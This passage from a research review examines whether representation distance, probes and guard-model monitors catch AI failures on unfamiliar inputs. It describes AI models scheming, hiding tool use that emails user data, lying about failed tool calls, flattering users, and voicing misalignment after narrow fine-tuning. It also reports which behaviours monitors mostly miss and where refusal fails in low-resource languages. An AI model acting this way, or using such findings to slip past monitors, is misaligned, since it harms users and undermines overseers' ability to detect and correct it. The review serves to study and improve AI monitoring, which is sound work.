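| 2 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.83 |

As *s* increases, AUROC and similarity both rise quickly at first and then level off in similar ways, so plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line. AUROC rises by 0.58 per unit of similarity from *s* = 0 to *s* = 1, and by 0.62 from *s* = 1 to *s* = 2. The line flattens where AUROC is almost 1.

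Ying and colleagues also measured how far R² falls when a condition of the theory fails. They tested the first two conditions on the Llama data about truth, where R² is normally 0.98, and the last two on simulated data.

| Condition | R² |
|---|---|
| Σ includes only the variation within classes | 0.83 |
| The reference probe is the difference between the class averages | 0.79 |
| Even the best probe separates the new classes poorly | 0.67 |
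| One class is much rarer than the other | 0.84 |

In the third case, each task still has its own nearly straight line, but the slopes differ, so one line cannot fit them all. Unequal class sizes also change the slope, which matters for monitoring because lies and dangerous requests are usually rare. A poor estimate of Σ can do even more damage. Keeping each number's variance but ignoring how the numbers vary together lowered R² for general text classification from 0.94 to 0.002.

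### Why it cannot warn at first contact

The reference probe needs labelled examples from the new domain. An agent that has just met an unfamiliar kind of conversation has none, so it can't use the similarity to decide whether to trust its probe or defer. Once a mentor has labelled enough examples, the agent can run the old probe on them and measure its AUROC without comparing directions.

The similarity therefore explains why a probe transferred or failed, but it can't predict either outcome. Ying and colleagues suggest that a reference probe trained without labels might remove this limit, but leave that to future work. For now, an agent in a new domain can rely only on the past performance of similar probes.

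### Harm probes that respond to wording

A probe's good result on familiar data can be a misleading guide to how it will do on new data. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate harmful requests from ordinary instructions, then tested them on new datasets. The table gives the probes' accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Harmful requests used in training | Same sources | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
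|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 86.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.2% | 7.5% | 15.2% |

The probes labelled most of the new harmful requests harmless. They did no better on larger models, and one probe on the 70-billion-parameter Llama flagged only 0.5% of HarmBench requests as harmful.

To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues replaced the harmful content of requests but kept the phrasing, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes correctly labelled only 8% to 37% of the altered requests as harmless. When the researchers also rephrased some of the altered requests, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes also reacted to single words, flagging 40% to 80% of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program).

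A classifier that only counted words and short phrases also did well on familiar data, usually with more than 95% accuracy, so a high score on familiar data doesn't show whether the probes relied on the same cues. Tsatsos found that his probes detected something beyond the text. On a set of prompts with misleading vocabulary, their AUROC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than that of a classifier given only the words. But on another set, the probes still flagged 29% to 42% of the prompts that sounded harmful but weren't.

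The collapse in Wang and colleagues' tests may exaggerate how much information the representation loses. They trained each probe on a single source of harmful requests and measured accuracy at a fixed threshold, which can be badly placed for new data even if the probe still ranks harmful requests above harmless ones. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, trained probes on 12 of 13 benchmarks, tested them on the one left out, and measured AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. For Llama-3.1-8B on HarmBench it was 0.81, far better than Wang and colleagues' accuracy suggests, although the two papers' set-ups differ in other ways. David and Fomin also cite earlier work by Fomin in which AUROC was 8 to 16 points lower on left-out datasets than on familiar ones.

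Adding a short instruction after the user's message, which asks the model to start its response by classifying the input, improved transfer. The probe reads the representation at the end of the instruction, and the system then removes the instruction so that it doesn't change the answer the user receives. On HarmBench, this raised Llama's AUROC from 0.81 to 0.91, though its average gain over nine datasets was about 4 points. Asking the model to choose between "A" and "B" worked about as well for ranking inputs as asking it to choose between "malicious" and "benign", so the gain came mostly from asking for a classification, not from the particular classes.

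In Gemma, harmful requests from different sources pointed in different directions, and the instruction aligned these directions. On a separate test, transfer to an unseen source rose from 0.74 to 0.93. In Llama and Qwen, the directions were already well aligned without the instruction, with figures of 0.93 and 0.96.

### Correctness probes and the cost of caution

Deferral would be easier with a probe that could detect whether the model's answer is right. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained such probes on seven datasets, including general knowledge, biology and mathematics. The probes transferred among three datasets of factual questions, but generally not to biology or mathematics. Probes trained on six of the datasets didn't work well on the seventh, and using more complex probes didn't solve the problem.

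Their title refers to the ordinary cosine between probes, which was below 0.5 for most pairs and correlated only moderately with transfer (0.59). Ying and colleagues argue that the relation is much closer than the ordinary cosine suggests. This objection concerns how to measure the angles between probes, so it doesn't affect the finding that the probes fail on new tasks.

Azizian and colleagues then tried to make the probes safe to use on an unseen task by raising the threshold for accepting an answer. They wanted the probe to accept at most 30% of wrong answers. On average, it accepted 34% of wrong answers and 52% of right ones with an ordinary threshold, and 9% of wrong answers and 24% of right ones with the most cautious method.

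Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions on a new task, 700 of them correctly, and defers to the mentor whenever the probe rejects its answer. With the ordinary threshold, it keeps 364 right answers and 102 wrong ones, an error rate of 22%. With the cautious threshold, it keeps 168 right and 27 wrong, an error rate of 14%, but it defers the other 805 questions, including 532 it had answered correctly.

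Distance might help identify tasks that are new to a probe. In Azizian and colleagues' plots, most tasks formed separate clusters, and right and wrong answers differed much less than the tasks did. A novelty score would therefore probably be high on a new task, even if the probe treats that task like any other. This is also the reason for running a novelty detector beside a guard model. But we couldn't tell from the distance alone whether the probe still works on the new task.

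*From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 kinds of input for correctness probes, including one based on Mahalanobis distance. On familiar data, a few hundred labelled examples were enough to train a good probe, and the model's raw representations were among the best inputs. Raw representations lost much of their advantage on other datasets, and especially on other types of question. More compressed inputs, such as the model's highest output probabilities, kept more of their performance. More complex probes generally transferred worse than linear ones.

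Probes transfer more easily between related tasks. In *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), a small neural network trained to predict correctness on school mathematics transferred well to olympiad problems, and nearly as well in reverse. On both, it beat the alternatives at deciding when a model should abstain. For robots, *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.81 on unseen tasks.

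### A probe for high stakes

An agent could also defer when a mistake would be very harmful, even if it is probably right. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations in which the model's response could lead to serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. GPT-4o wrote the training conversations in many styles and languages. The researchers removed those that a word-counting classifier could sort by giveaway words such as "trivial". This may have prevented the reliance on vocabulary that Wang and colleagues found.

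The researchers tested the probes on six outside datasets, including medical notes, mental-health conversations and requests to use software tools. Their workshop abstract gives an average AUROC above 0.91. The probes match the performance of medium-sized language models used as monitors, with about a millionth of the computation, because the monitored model has already computed the representations. The test was somewhat easier than real use because GPT-4o also labelled the outside datasets and the researchers dropped conversations with ambiguous stakes.

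The best probe was also weaker at strict thresholds than its average suggests. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught 43% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor. If 10 conversations in 1,000 were high-stakes, the probe would catch about four and raise about ten false alarms. McKenzie and colleagues therefore recommend using it as a first filter that passes uncertain cases to a monitor that needs more compute. Adding 32 labelled conversations from the setting where the probe would run improved its performance significantly.

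### Looking for a direction that will transfer

When no such labels exist, the training data may still contain a direction that transfers. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a deception probe on role-play and tested it on three other kinds of deception. Its AUROC was 0.874 for denying insider trading when questioned, 0.706 for hiding it in a report and 0.606 for deliberate underperformance.

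The researchers divided the representation into the 100 directions in which the role-play data varied most. Using labels from the new data, they searched for the few directions on which a probe trained only on role-play would transfer best. Between 8 and 15 directions were enough to raise the two weaker results to 0.929 and 0.832. Most of these were not the directions the original probe weighted most heavily.

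They then tried to find good directions without using the new labels. A language model read the role-play examples at the two extremes of each direction, described the contrast and rated how likely it was to apply elsewhere. A probe limited to the 19 best-rated directions had an AUROC of 0.881 on insider-trading reports, which was most of the possible gain, but only 0.662 on underperformance. Both results come from one model and one source of training data.

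Looking for a single direction that detects all deception may be the wrong goal. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, improved AUROC by 0.032 with one universal probe, but by 0.108 when they chose the best probe for each type of deception after seeing the results. In practice, a developer would have to know in advance which type to expect. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) describes an extreme case, a set of lies about hazardous knowledge that only a probe trained on the benchmark itself could detect.

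### Checking how the model reached its answer

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) use the parts of the representation that a model uses to produce its answer to predict whether its answer is correct. One of their tasks asks whether an item costs between two amounts, such as $5 and $10. Earlier research found that the model compares the price with each limit, and experiments can locate the part of the representation that holds each result.

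Huang and colleagues copy that part from the model's run on a new question into its runs on older questions that it answered correctly, a method they call counterfactual simulation. If the new price is above the upper limit, for example, the copied part should change a "yes" to a "no". The more often the older answers change as they should, the more likely the model has handled the new question correctly.

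They tested it on five tasks, changing details that shouldn't affect the answer. The table gives the AUROC for predicting correct answers on three tasks, before and after a change.

| Task and change | Ordinary probe | Model's confidence | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, with a new currency format | 0.955 → 0.627 | 0.793 → 0.631 | 0.907 → 0.856 |
| Which of two named people a sentence refers to, with names from another language | 0.822 → 0.607 | 0.935 → 0.767 | 0.999 → 0.997 |
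| Multiple-choice exams, with distracting text | 0.804 → 0.694 | 0.810 → 0.770 | 0.785 → 0.810 |

The ordinary probe performed best on familiar price questions but barely better than guessing after the currency changed. Counterfactual simulation performed best in eight of the ten shifted tests. Unlike Mahalanobis cosine similarity, it needs no labels from the new data, so an agent could use it as a warning when it first encounters that data.

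But the method works only for tasks where researchers at least partly understand how the model solves them, and each prediction requires running the model many times. Its advantage was small on the exam questions, which cover so many subjects that the model has no single known way of solving them. The tests also changed only how each task was presented, so they don't show what would happen on a new kind of task.

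A direction can also transfer even if the model doesn't use it to answer questions. Ying and colleagues added truth directions to a model's internal activity as it answered factual questions. Most domain-specific directions slightly increased the model's preference for the correct answer, but the general direction, which detected lies in every domain, slightly reduced it.

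## Whether distance tracks safe behaviour in language models

A guard model learns from labelled examples of safe and unsafe conversations, so, like a probe, it can miss kinds of misbehaviour absent from its training data. A distance measure might catch some of these, because it needs only examples of ordinary conversations. Feng and colleagues tested this with the MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution) benchmark, which is unrelated to the materials benchmark of the same name.

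### Seven kinds of unforeseen misbehaviour

It is hard to test a commercial guard model on failures it has never seen, because its developers have already trained it on vast safety datasets. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own guard models on a deliberately narrow set of 85,164 conversations. They took prompts from an existing collection, had a language model answer them with varying degrees of harmful intent, and used a second model to sort the results into safe and unsafe. They then tested the guard models on seven kinds of misbehaviour that the training set excluded:

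- **Jailbreaks.** The assistant complies with a harmful request that the user has disguised.
- **Failed or missing tools.** The assistant claims that a function call worked when it failed, or pretends to have a tool that doesn't exist.
- **Hidden tool use.** The assistant checks whether 17 is prime, as asked, but also emails the user's data to someone else without saying so.
- **Insecure code.** The assistant writes a program with a security hole.
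- **Scheming.** The assistant's reasoning describes a hidden goal and how to avoid detection.
- **Extreme sycophancy.** The assistant showers the user with praise, whatever the user has done.
- **Controlling.** The assistant subtly steers the user towards harmful choices.

The first four involve unusual prompts, and the other three pair ordinary prompts with unusual answers. To check whether these behaviours had leaked into the training data, the researchers had a language model search a sample of the training conversations for each one. It usually reported matches in under 1% of the conversations, and most of those matches were false positives. The underlying models' pretraining data probably included text about such behaviour, but the researchers argue that models learn what counts as safe mainly from later training.

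### Adding novelty to a guard model's score

The main results use Gemma 2 9B, an open language model, fine-tuned to output a higher number when a conversation is more likely to be unsafe. Feng and colleagues ran the safe training conversations through this guard model and recorded its last hidden layer at the final token. They fitted a single mean and covariance matrix to these representations. A new conversation's novelty score is the Mahalanobis distance of its representation from that mean.

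They also tested perplexity as a novelty score. They fine-tuned another copy of the language model to predict the safe conversations token by token, then measured how badly it predicted new ones:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_i\right)$$

Here *N* is the number of tokens and *p*<sub>i</sub> is the probability the model gives to token *i*. If the model gives every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10.

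The monitor adds the two kinds of score together:

$$S(x) = S_{\text{guard}}(x) + \lambda\, S_{\text{novelty}}(x)$$

The researchers chose the largest weight λ that didn't reduce recall on familiar kinds of unsafe conversation, so the choice didn't depend on the new kinds.

### What the combination caught

The table gives each monitor's recall at a false positive rate of 1% on familiar safe conversations.

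| Test set | Guard model alone | With perplexity | With distance | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Failed or missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
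| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

The average includes the familiar conversations in the top row. For the seven new kinds of conversation alone, recall was 31.3% for the guard model, 38.1% for distance and 39.2% for both together.

Distance helped most in detecting jailbreaks and scheming. It made almost no practical difference in detecting insecure code or deception about tools, where even the best combination missed more than nine in ten cases. The to-do list conversation, in which a novelty detector caught an assistant lying about a failed function call, is an exception, because it belongs to the set on failed or missing tools, where the monitor with distance caught only 2.7% of cases.

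Adding distance raised average recall for all six guard models tested, by 2.6 to 7.6 percentage points. A guard model with 1.5 billion parameters, combined with both novelty scores, slightly outperformed one about twenty times larger without them (36.7% against 36.0%). But the gain depends on the false positive rate the developer accepts. With Gemma 2 9B, distance added about 1 point at a rate of 0.5% and 12 points at 2%.

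Similar training examples helped much more where they were available. When Feng and colleagues added the conversations about hidden tool use to the guard model's training data, its recall on failed or missing tools rose from 0.6% to 28.4%. Training on all the other kinds of misbehaviour raised recall to 81.6% for scheming but only 1.9% for insecure code. More varied training data can therefore help a guard model detect kinds of misbehaviour it wasn't trained on, but not reliably.

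### Harmless conversations in Swahili

The 1% false positive rate applies only to safe conversations that resemble the training data. The benchmark also includes 500 harmless Swahili conversations, which do not resemble that data, and the guard model alone flagged none of them. Adding perplexity raised the share flagged to 10.9%, and adding distance raised it to 98.4%.

The same distance-based monitor flagged 1.8% of the conversations containing insecure code. Changing the language moved the representation far from the training data, while a security hole usually did not move it far enough to trigger an alarm. A threshold on this score can't correctly separate the harmless conversations from those with insecure code, because the harmless ones are further from the training data.

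The researchers then added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the reference data used to compute the distance. The share of harmless Swahili conversations flagged fell from 98.4% to 7.6%, and average recall on unsafe conversations stayed at 44.8%. If a service received 1,000 harmless Swahili conversations a day, its mentor would review about 76 instead of 984. An agent with a mentor could collect the 20 examples by asking the mentor.

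This repair requires someone to confirm that the unfamiliar conversations are harmless, since the distance doesn't measure harm. It may also make harmful Swahili conversations look familiar, leaving only the guard model to catch them. MOOD contains no harmful Swahili conversations, so it doesn't test how well the guard model would catch them.

### Why some misbehaviour looks familiar

To understand these results, Feng and colleagues plotted the representations of a larger guard model, based on Qwen2.5-32B, along the directions in which the representations varied most. The familiar conversations lay mainly along a single line, which the researchers call the safe-unsafe axis. Sycophantic and controlling conversations also lay along this axis, but conversations with insecure code or deception about tools lay far from it.

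They report that distance helped most on the sets far from the axis. This is true of relative gains, but recall on those sets started near zero. In the plotted model, distance raised recall from 0% to 3.2% on insecure code, and from 55.7% to 62.2% on sycophancy. The sets near the axis gained more in percentage points, so the monitor could still miss a conversation that was visibly far from the axis. One possible reason is that when the guard model rates a conversation as clearly safe, its low score can cancel out a large distance when the two are combined.

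In the plot, many of the test conversations also looked similar to the training data. The researchers' explanation is that representations "can collapse distinctions that are not relevant within the model's training set". Narrowly trained image classifiers show the same feature collapse. The guard model's training did not require it to separate secure programs from insecure ones.

However, a less specialised representation helped little here. Measuring distance in the original Gemma model, before its training as a guard, gave an average recall of 39.4%. Averaging the guard model's representations over all the tokens gave 39.3%, barely better than using no distance. The final token's representation probably works best because the guard model's classifier uses it, and because it is the only one that can draw on the whole conversation.

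Perplexity fails in a different way, because it averages over tokens and can hide a few surprising ones. If a model gives 98 tokens in a 100-token conversation a probability of 0.5 and the other two a probability of 0.001, the perplexity is about 2.3, compared with 2 if all 100 had a probability of 0.5. A deceptive function call may involve only a few odd tokens. Sycophantic answers contain flattery throughout, which may be why perplexity improved recall on them more than distance did.

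### Other novelty-based guardrails

*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a guardrail that uses Lee and colleagues' distance to the nearest class mean, with "safe" and "unsafe" as the two classes. A typical unsafe request therefore counts as familiar, and the guard model has to recognise the harm. The distance in MOOD is measured from safe conversations only, so known kinds of harm can raise it too.

Perplexity can also be high because a text uses rare words. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) compares the probability of a text under a fine-tuned model with its probability under the original model. Rare words lower both probabilities, so much of their effect cancels. Relative Mahalanobis distance similarly cancels variation common to all the data.

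*PROOD* (Tint, 2025) scores the prompt and the model's response together, because a disguised request can look harmless until the model answers it. On three benchmarks, this improved F1, which combines precision and recall, by up to 6.3 points (from 0.871 to 0.934). Scoring the response should also help with failures like those in MOOD where the prompt is ordinary.

### How far refusal travels between languages

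Translation tests how far safe behaviour transfers, because it changes the form of a request but not the harm in it. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) gave the same requests to three open models in 23 languages and grouped the languages by their share of a large collection of web pages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages with more than 1% of the pages, 78.9% in those with 0.1% to 1%, and 43.9% in those with less than 0.1%. In the last group, which includes Swahili, Amharic and Yoruba, they refused only 9.8% of harmless requests, so they were not refusing at random.

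A model might comply with a harmful request because it doesn't recognise the harm, or because it recognises the harm but fails to act on it. To find out which, Aziz and colleagues took the average representation of harmful requests in ten well-resourced languages and subtracted the average for harmless ones. A request's harmfulness score is its position along the resulting direction. In the least-resourced languages, the score ranked harmful requests above harmless ones far better than chance, with an AUROC above 0.85 in most of the 23 languages. But harmful requests scored lower than they did in well-resourced languages.

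Suppose a model refuses a request when its harm score exceeds 5. In English, harmful requests score about 7 and harmless ones about 1. In Swahili, they score about 4 and −1. Every harmful request still scores above every harmless one, but none reaches the threshold. One or two labelled examples of each kind in the new language were often enough to improve a harm classifier's threshold. Using 32 of each, Aziz and colleagues strengthened the harm signal in requests their classifier classified as harmful and removed it from the others. The average gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests rose to 54.5 points, from about 34 without correction.

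*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) reported that a direction that controls refusal in one language also changes refusal in others. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, extended the test to three languages with fewer resources, using Qwen2.5-14B. The table shows how often the model complied with harmful requests and how well its representations separated those requests from harmless ones, measured by a silhouette score. This score is near 0 when two groups overlap and near 1 when they are compact and far apart.

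| Language | Complied with harmful requests | Separation |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | 0.085 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 0.065 |

Compliance rose as separation fell, except between Bashkir and Tajik, where the order was reversed. This is some of the most direct evidence that representations track safe behaviour, though it covers only five languages and one model.

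The angles between refusal directions predicted behaviour less well. The Bashkir and Tajik directions diverged substantially from the English one, yet suppressing the English direction still removed nearly all refusal in both languages. Strengthening it only partly reduced compliance, from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. The direction computed from Bashkir did not reliably control refusal even in Bashkir. Ivanova concludes that transfer depends on how well safety training worked in the source language, and that geometry and behaviour are partly independent.

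Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, seem to contradict Aziz and his co-authors. They measured how much of the English harm signal survives in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili:

$$\text{retained} = \frac{r_{\text{en}}^\top r_{\ell}}{r_{\text{en}}^\top r_{\text{en}}} \times 100\%$$

Here *r*<sub>en</sub> is the average harmful representation minus the average harmless one in English, and *r*<sub>ℓ</sub> is the same difference in the other language. If the English difference is (4, 0) and the other is (0.2, 3), the model retains 5%, because most of the second difference points elsewhere. The figure was below 10% for every combination of model and language except Swahili in Llama, where it was 27%. Rewriting the requests to suit the local culture changed their direction only slightly.

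A small retained share can still allow good ranking if the scores within each group vary little. That explains only part of the disagreement, because some of the shares were negative, including −7% for Amharic in Llama, where harmful requests lay slightly towards the harmless side. The two studies also used different prompts, layers and source languages, and Oppong and colleagues did not check whether the models refused. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) concludes that safety training in well-resourced languages doesn't carry over reliably unless it includes some data in the target language.

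Given these results, MOOD's false alarms on Swahili conversations could be reasonable warnings about the model. They count as mistakes under the benchmark because the conversations were harmless. But the alarms flag unfamiliar input, and models refuse harmful requests less reliably in languages like Swahili.

### When narrow training changes distant behaviour

Fine-tuning can also spread unsafe behaviour to questions far from the training tasks. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant wrote insecure code without mentioning it. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% before the fine-tuning. For example, it said that AI should enslave humans. With GPT-4.1,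 the figure was about 50%. They call this emergent misalignment.

Betley and colleagues' result with insecure code is a reason not to assume that a change in behaviour stays close to the examples that caused it. The content of the examples doesn't fully determine the effect. The same code did not cause similar misalignment when the user in the training data explicitly asked for insecure code, for instance for teaching. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model responds to the intent the examples imply.

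Similarity to the training data still mattered. Asking for answers as Python strings, which resemble that data, increased misalignment in every model trained on insecure code, including some that had seemed unaffected.

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) later found large differences between models. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, excluding test prompts on the same subject as the training data. They scored the increase in misbehaviour as a share of the largest increase possible, so a rise from 20% to 60% scores 0.5. Average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.079 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, the two newest models. Part of Ministral's score may reflect lost ability, and the fine-tuning method may have had little effect on Qwen3.8 because of its unusual architecture.

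A low rate on the original eight questions did not rule out change elsewhere. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced a rate of 0.00 on those questions, but discrimination rose by 0.18 on the new score.

The kind of similarity also matters. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) crossed three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). They fine-tuned a model on bad answers from one combination and tested it on all twelve. Misalignment spread more to other subjects within the same task than to other tasks within the same subject. A distance that mainly reflects subject matter would therefore miss much of the pattern. Good behaviour spread even more widely, since fine-tuning the misaligned models on good answers from almost any one combination removed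 nearly all the misalignment.

### Distance and misbehaviour measured together

Li, Dai and colleagues came closest to testing whether distance predicts how far such behaviour spreads. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), they took 822 prompts from real users and measured how far each lay from the harmful training prompts, using the model's representations from *before* the fine-tuning:

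$$d(x) = 1 - \cos(z_x, \mu_{\text{train}})$$

Here *z*<sub>x</sub> is the representation of the new prompt and μ<sub>train</sub> is the average representation of the training prompts. A language model scored how harmful the fine-tuned model's answers were, from 0 to 100. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, so prompts closer to the harmful training examples tended to get more harmful answers. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was −0.07.

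The correlation overstates how well distance predicts a single answer, because the researchers averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the result from the best layer. Open-endedness may also explain part of the correlation for three of the four training datasets, because open-ended prompts leave more room for harmful answers and tended to lie closer to those datasets. The correlation was also strong for the fourth dataset, insecure code, which did not have this problem.

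In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found a weaker link for single prompts. Representations from before fine-tuning explained 20% to 50% of the variation in how aligned the model's answers were afterwards. Prompts whose representations overlapped more with those of the training prompts also shifted in more similar ways during fine-tuning. The overlap explained 84% of the variation in that similarity at a middle layer, but 26% at the last layer.

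The model behaved worse on prompts closer to the fine-tuning data, because that data was harmful and the model's earlier safety training had more influence further away. A novelty detector that used the fine-tuning data as its reference would therefore have let the model answer the prompts it handled worst and made it defer on those it handled better. The reference set must contain only safe examples, which is why Plaut's agent stores a mentor's choices rather than its own.

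The result also depended on the distance formula. For Gemma 3 trained on insecure code, prompts that were farther away in straight-line distance got worse answers, the opposite of the result with cosine distance. The representations all pointed in nearly the same direction but varied widely in length, so straight-line distance mostly measured length.

Distance also failed to predict harmfulness when prompts differed only slightly. Li and colleagues paraphrased eight questions or added a few random tokens to them, leaving the meaning intact. With added tokens, the average harmfulness of the answers to a question still varied by 52 to 74 points, depending on the model. For both kinds of change, the correlation between distance and harmfulness ranged from −0.23 to 0.07. A direction fitted to the harmfulness scores of other prompts did better, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.75, but fitting it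 required examples of the model's misbehaviour. Distance therefore predicted harmfulness much better across prompts on different subjects than across versions of one prompt, although local generalization matters most between similar prompts.

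## Distance signals in robots and game-playing agents

A robot or game-playing agent chooses hundreds of actions in a row, and each action affects what it sees next. If a robot's gripper ends up a centimetre off, the next camera image looks slightly different from the training images, which makes the next action less reliable. According to *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), recent robot controllers can often handle a brief unfamiliar moment, but several unfamiliar observations in a row are likely to cause errors that build up until the controller can't recover. The paper's novelty score therefore combines recent steps.

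Acting over many steps also makes warnings harder to get right. An alarm that sounds after the robot has dropped a glass is correct but too late, and every request for help takes the mentor's time. Checking at every step gives more chances for a false alarm. If a detector wrongly fired on 1% of steps, independently each time, it would interrupt 87% of successful runs of 200 steps. Researchers therefore usually count false alarms per run.

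### Asking for help in CoinRun

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested several rules for when an agent should ask for help in CoinRun, a simple video game. Plaut, whose theory of asking for help relies on distance, is a co-author. The agent earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing otherwise. In training the coin is always at the far right, but in testing it can be anywhere. The trained agent tends to jump over a coin in the middle of a level and keep running to the right-hand wall.

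This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one in training but no longer does. Running to the right earned the same reward as getting the coin until the coin's position changed.

The mentor was a second agent trained on the test levels. The researchers compared three kinds of rule:

- **Action confidence.** The agent asks when it is unsure which action to take, for example because its highest action probability is low. There were five versions.
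- **Novelty.** The agent asks when Deep SVDD gives a high score. Deep SVDD is a network trained to map familiar inputs close to a central point, so the distance from that point measures novelty. One version used the raw game image and another used the agent's own representation, taken from its penultimate layer.
- **Chance.** The agent asks with a fixed probability at every step.

They ran the rules on 1,000 levels and compared them at equal rates of asking. Every rule did better than never asking. Deep SVDD on the agent's representation beat the confidence rules, while Deep SVDD on the raw image barely beat them. But asking at random clearly beat the confidence rules and did about as well as Deep SVDD.

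The timing of the requests probably explains this. Under the confidence rules, most requests came at the right-hand wall, after the agent had passed the coin, and few came when it met the coin. Random requests came throughout the level, so the mentor could step in earlier. Deep SVDD on the agent's representation also produced requests throughout the level, but Trinh and colleagues found no connection between them and the coin's appearance. Its good result may therefore have come from frequent, early requests rather than from detecting what had changed.

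### What the agent's representation left out

To see how much better the agent could do, the researchers trained two policies for when to ask the mentor for help. They trained both on the test levels themselves, which a deployed agent could not do. One policy used the raw image and the other used only the agent's representation. Both greatly outperformed every other rule, and even the mentor playing alone, but they asked at different moments.

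| Input to the policy | Asked when the coin was present | Asked when it was absent |
|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 11.4% of the time | 0% |
| Agent's representation | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The second policy requested the mentor's help near ledges, wherever the coin was. Many coins in the test levels lay on ledges, so this was a good strategy even for a policy that couldn't detect coins. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's representation doesn't capture the coin. Running right always earned the reward in training, so the agent could succeed without representing the coin. The imaginary antibiotic agent dropped the penicillin allergy from its representation for a similar reason. The evidence is indirect, and training a probe to find the coin would be a more direct test.

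A distance could register a coin in an unusual place if the representation included the coin, but the signal might be weak. Trinh and colleagues suggest that Deep SVDD did poorly on raw images because the coin takes up very few pixels compared with the background and monsters. Even if a detector picked up the change in the scene, that would not show that the agent was pursuing the wrong goal.

The problem is harder when the scene hardly changes. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent that had to visit marked places in the right order. During training, a partner sometimes showed it the order, and the agent learned to follow the partner. The researchers then paired it with a partner that visited the places in the worst possible order, and the agent followed that one too. It was still following a partner between the same kinds of places, so a distance based on single images would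 have changed little. The agent also received its previous reward as an input, so a series of penalties might have looked unusual, but only after it had started making mistakes.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) notes that Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, called such failures "malign", in contrast to "benign" ones, in which the agent stops acting capably. A malign failure may lack the hesitation or clumsy movements that can reveal a benign one. The paper's remedy is to train on more situations in which the intended goal and its substitute lead to different actions. In CoinRun, that would mean placing the coin elsewhere in some training levels.

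### Sharing control in nineteen environments

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh et al., 2025) extended the test from CoinRun alone to 19 environments: 3 grid mazes, 11 video games and 5 tasks for a simulated robot arm. A "novice" first masters the training tasks without interacting with the expert that will later help it. On unfamiliar tasks, a coordination policy then decides at each step whether the novice or the expert acts, so control can return to the novice after the expert has stepped in.

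Help has a price in this benchmark. On each step where the expert acts, the score is

$$r = R(s,a) - \alpha \bar R$$

where *R*(*s*, *a*) is the ordinary reward for taking action *a* in state *s*, *R̄* is the expert's average reward per step, and α sets the cost of help. If the expert usually earns 10 points in 100 steps, *R̄* is 0.1. With α = 0.4, each step of help costs 0.04, so leaving the whole task to the expert earns about 6 points instead of 10. The researchers combined results over several values of α, because some mentors' time is more expensive than others'.

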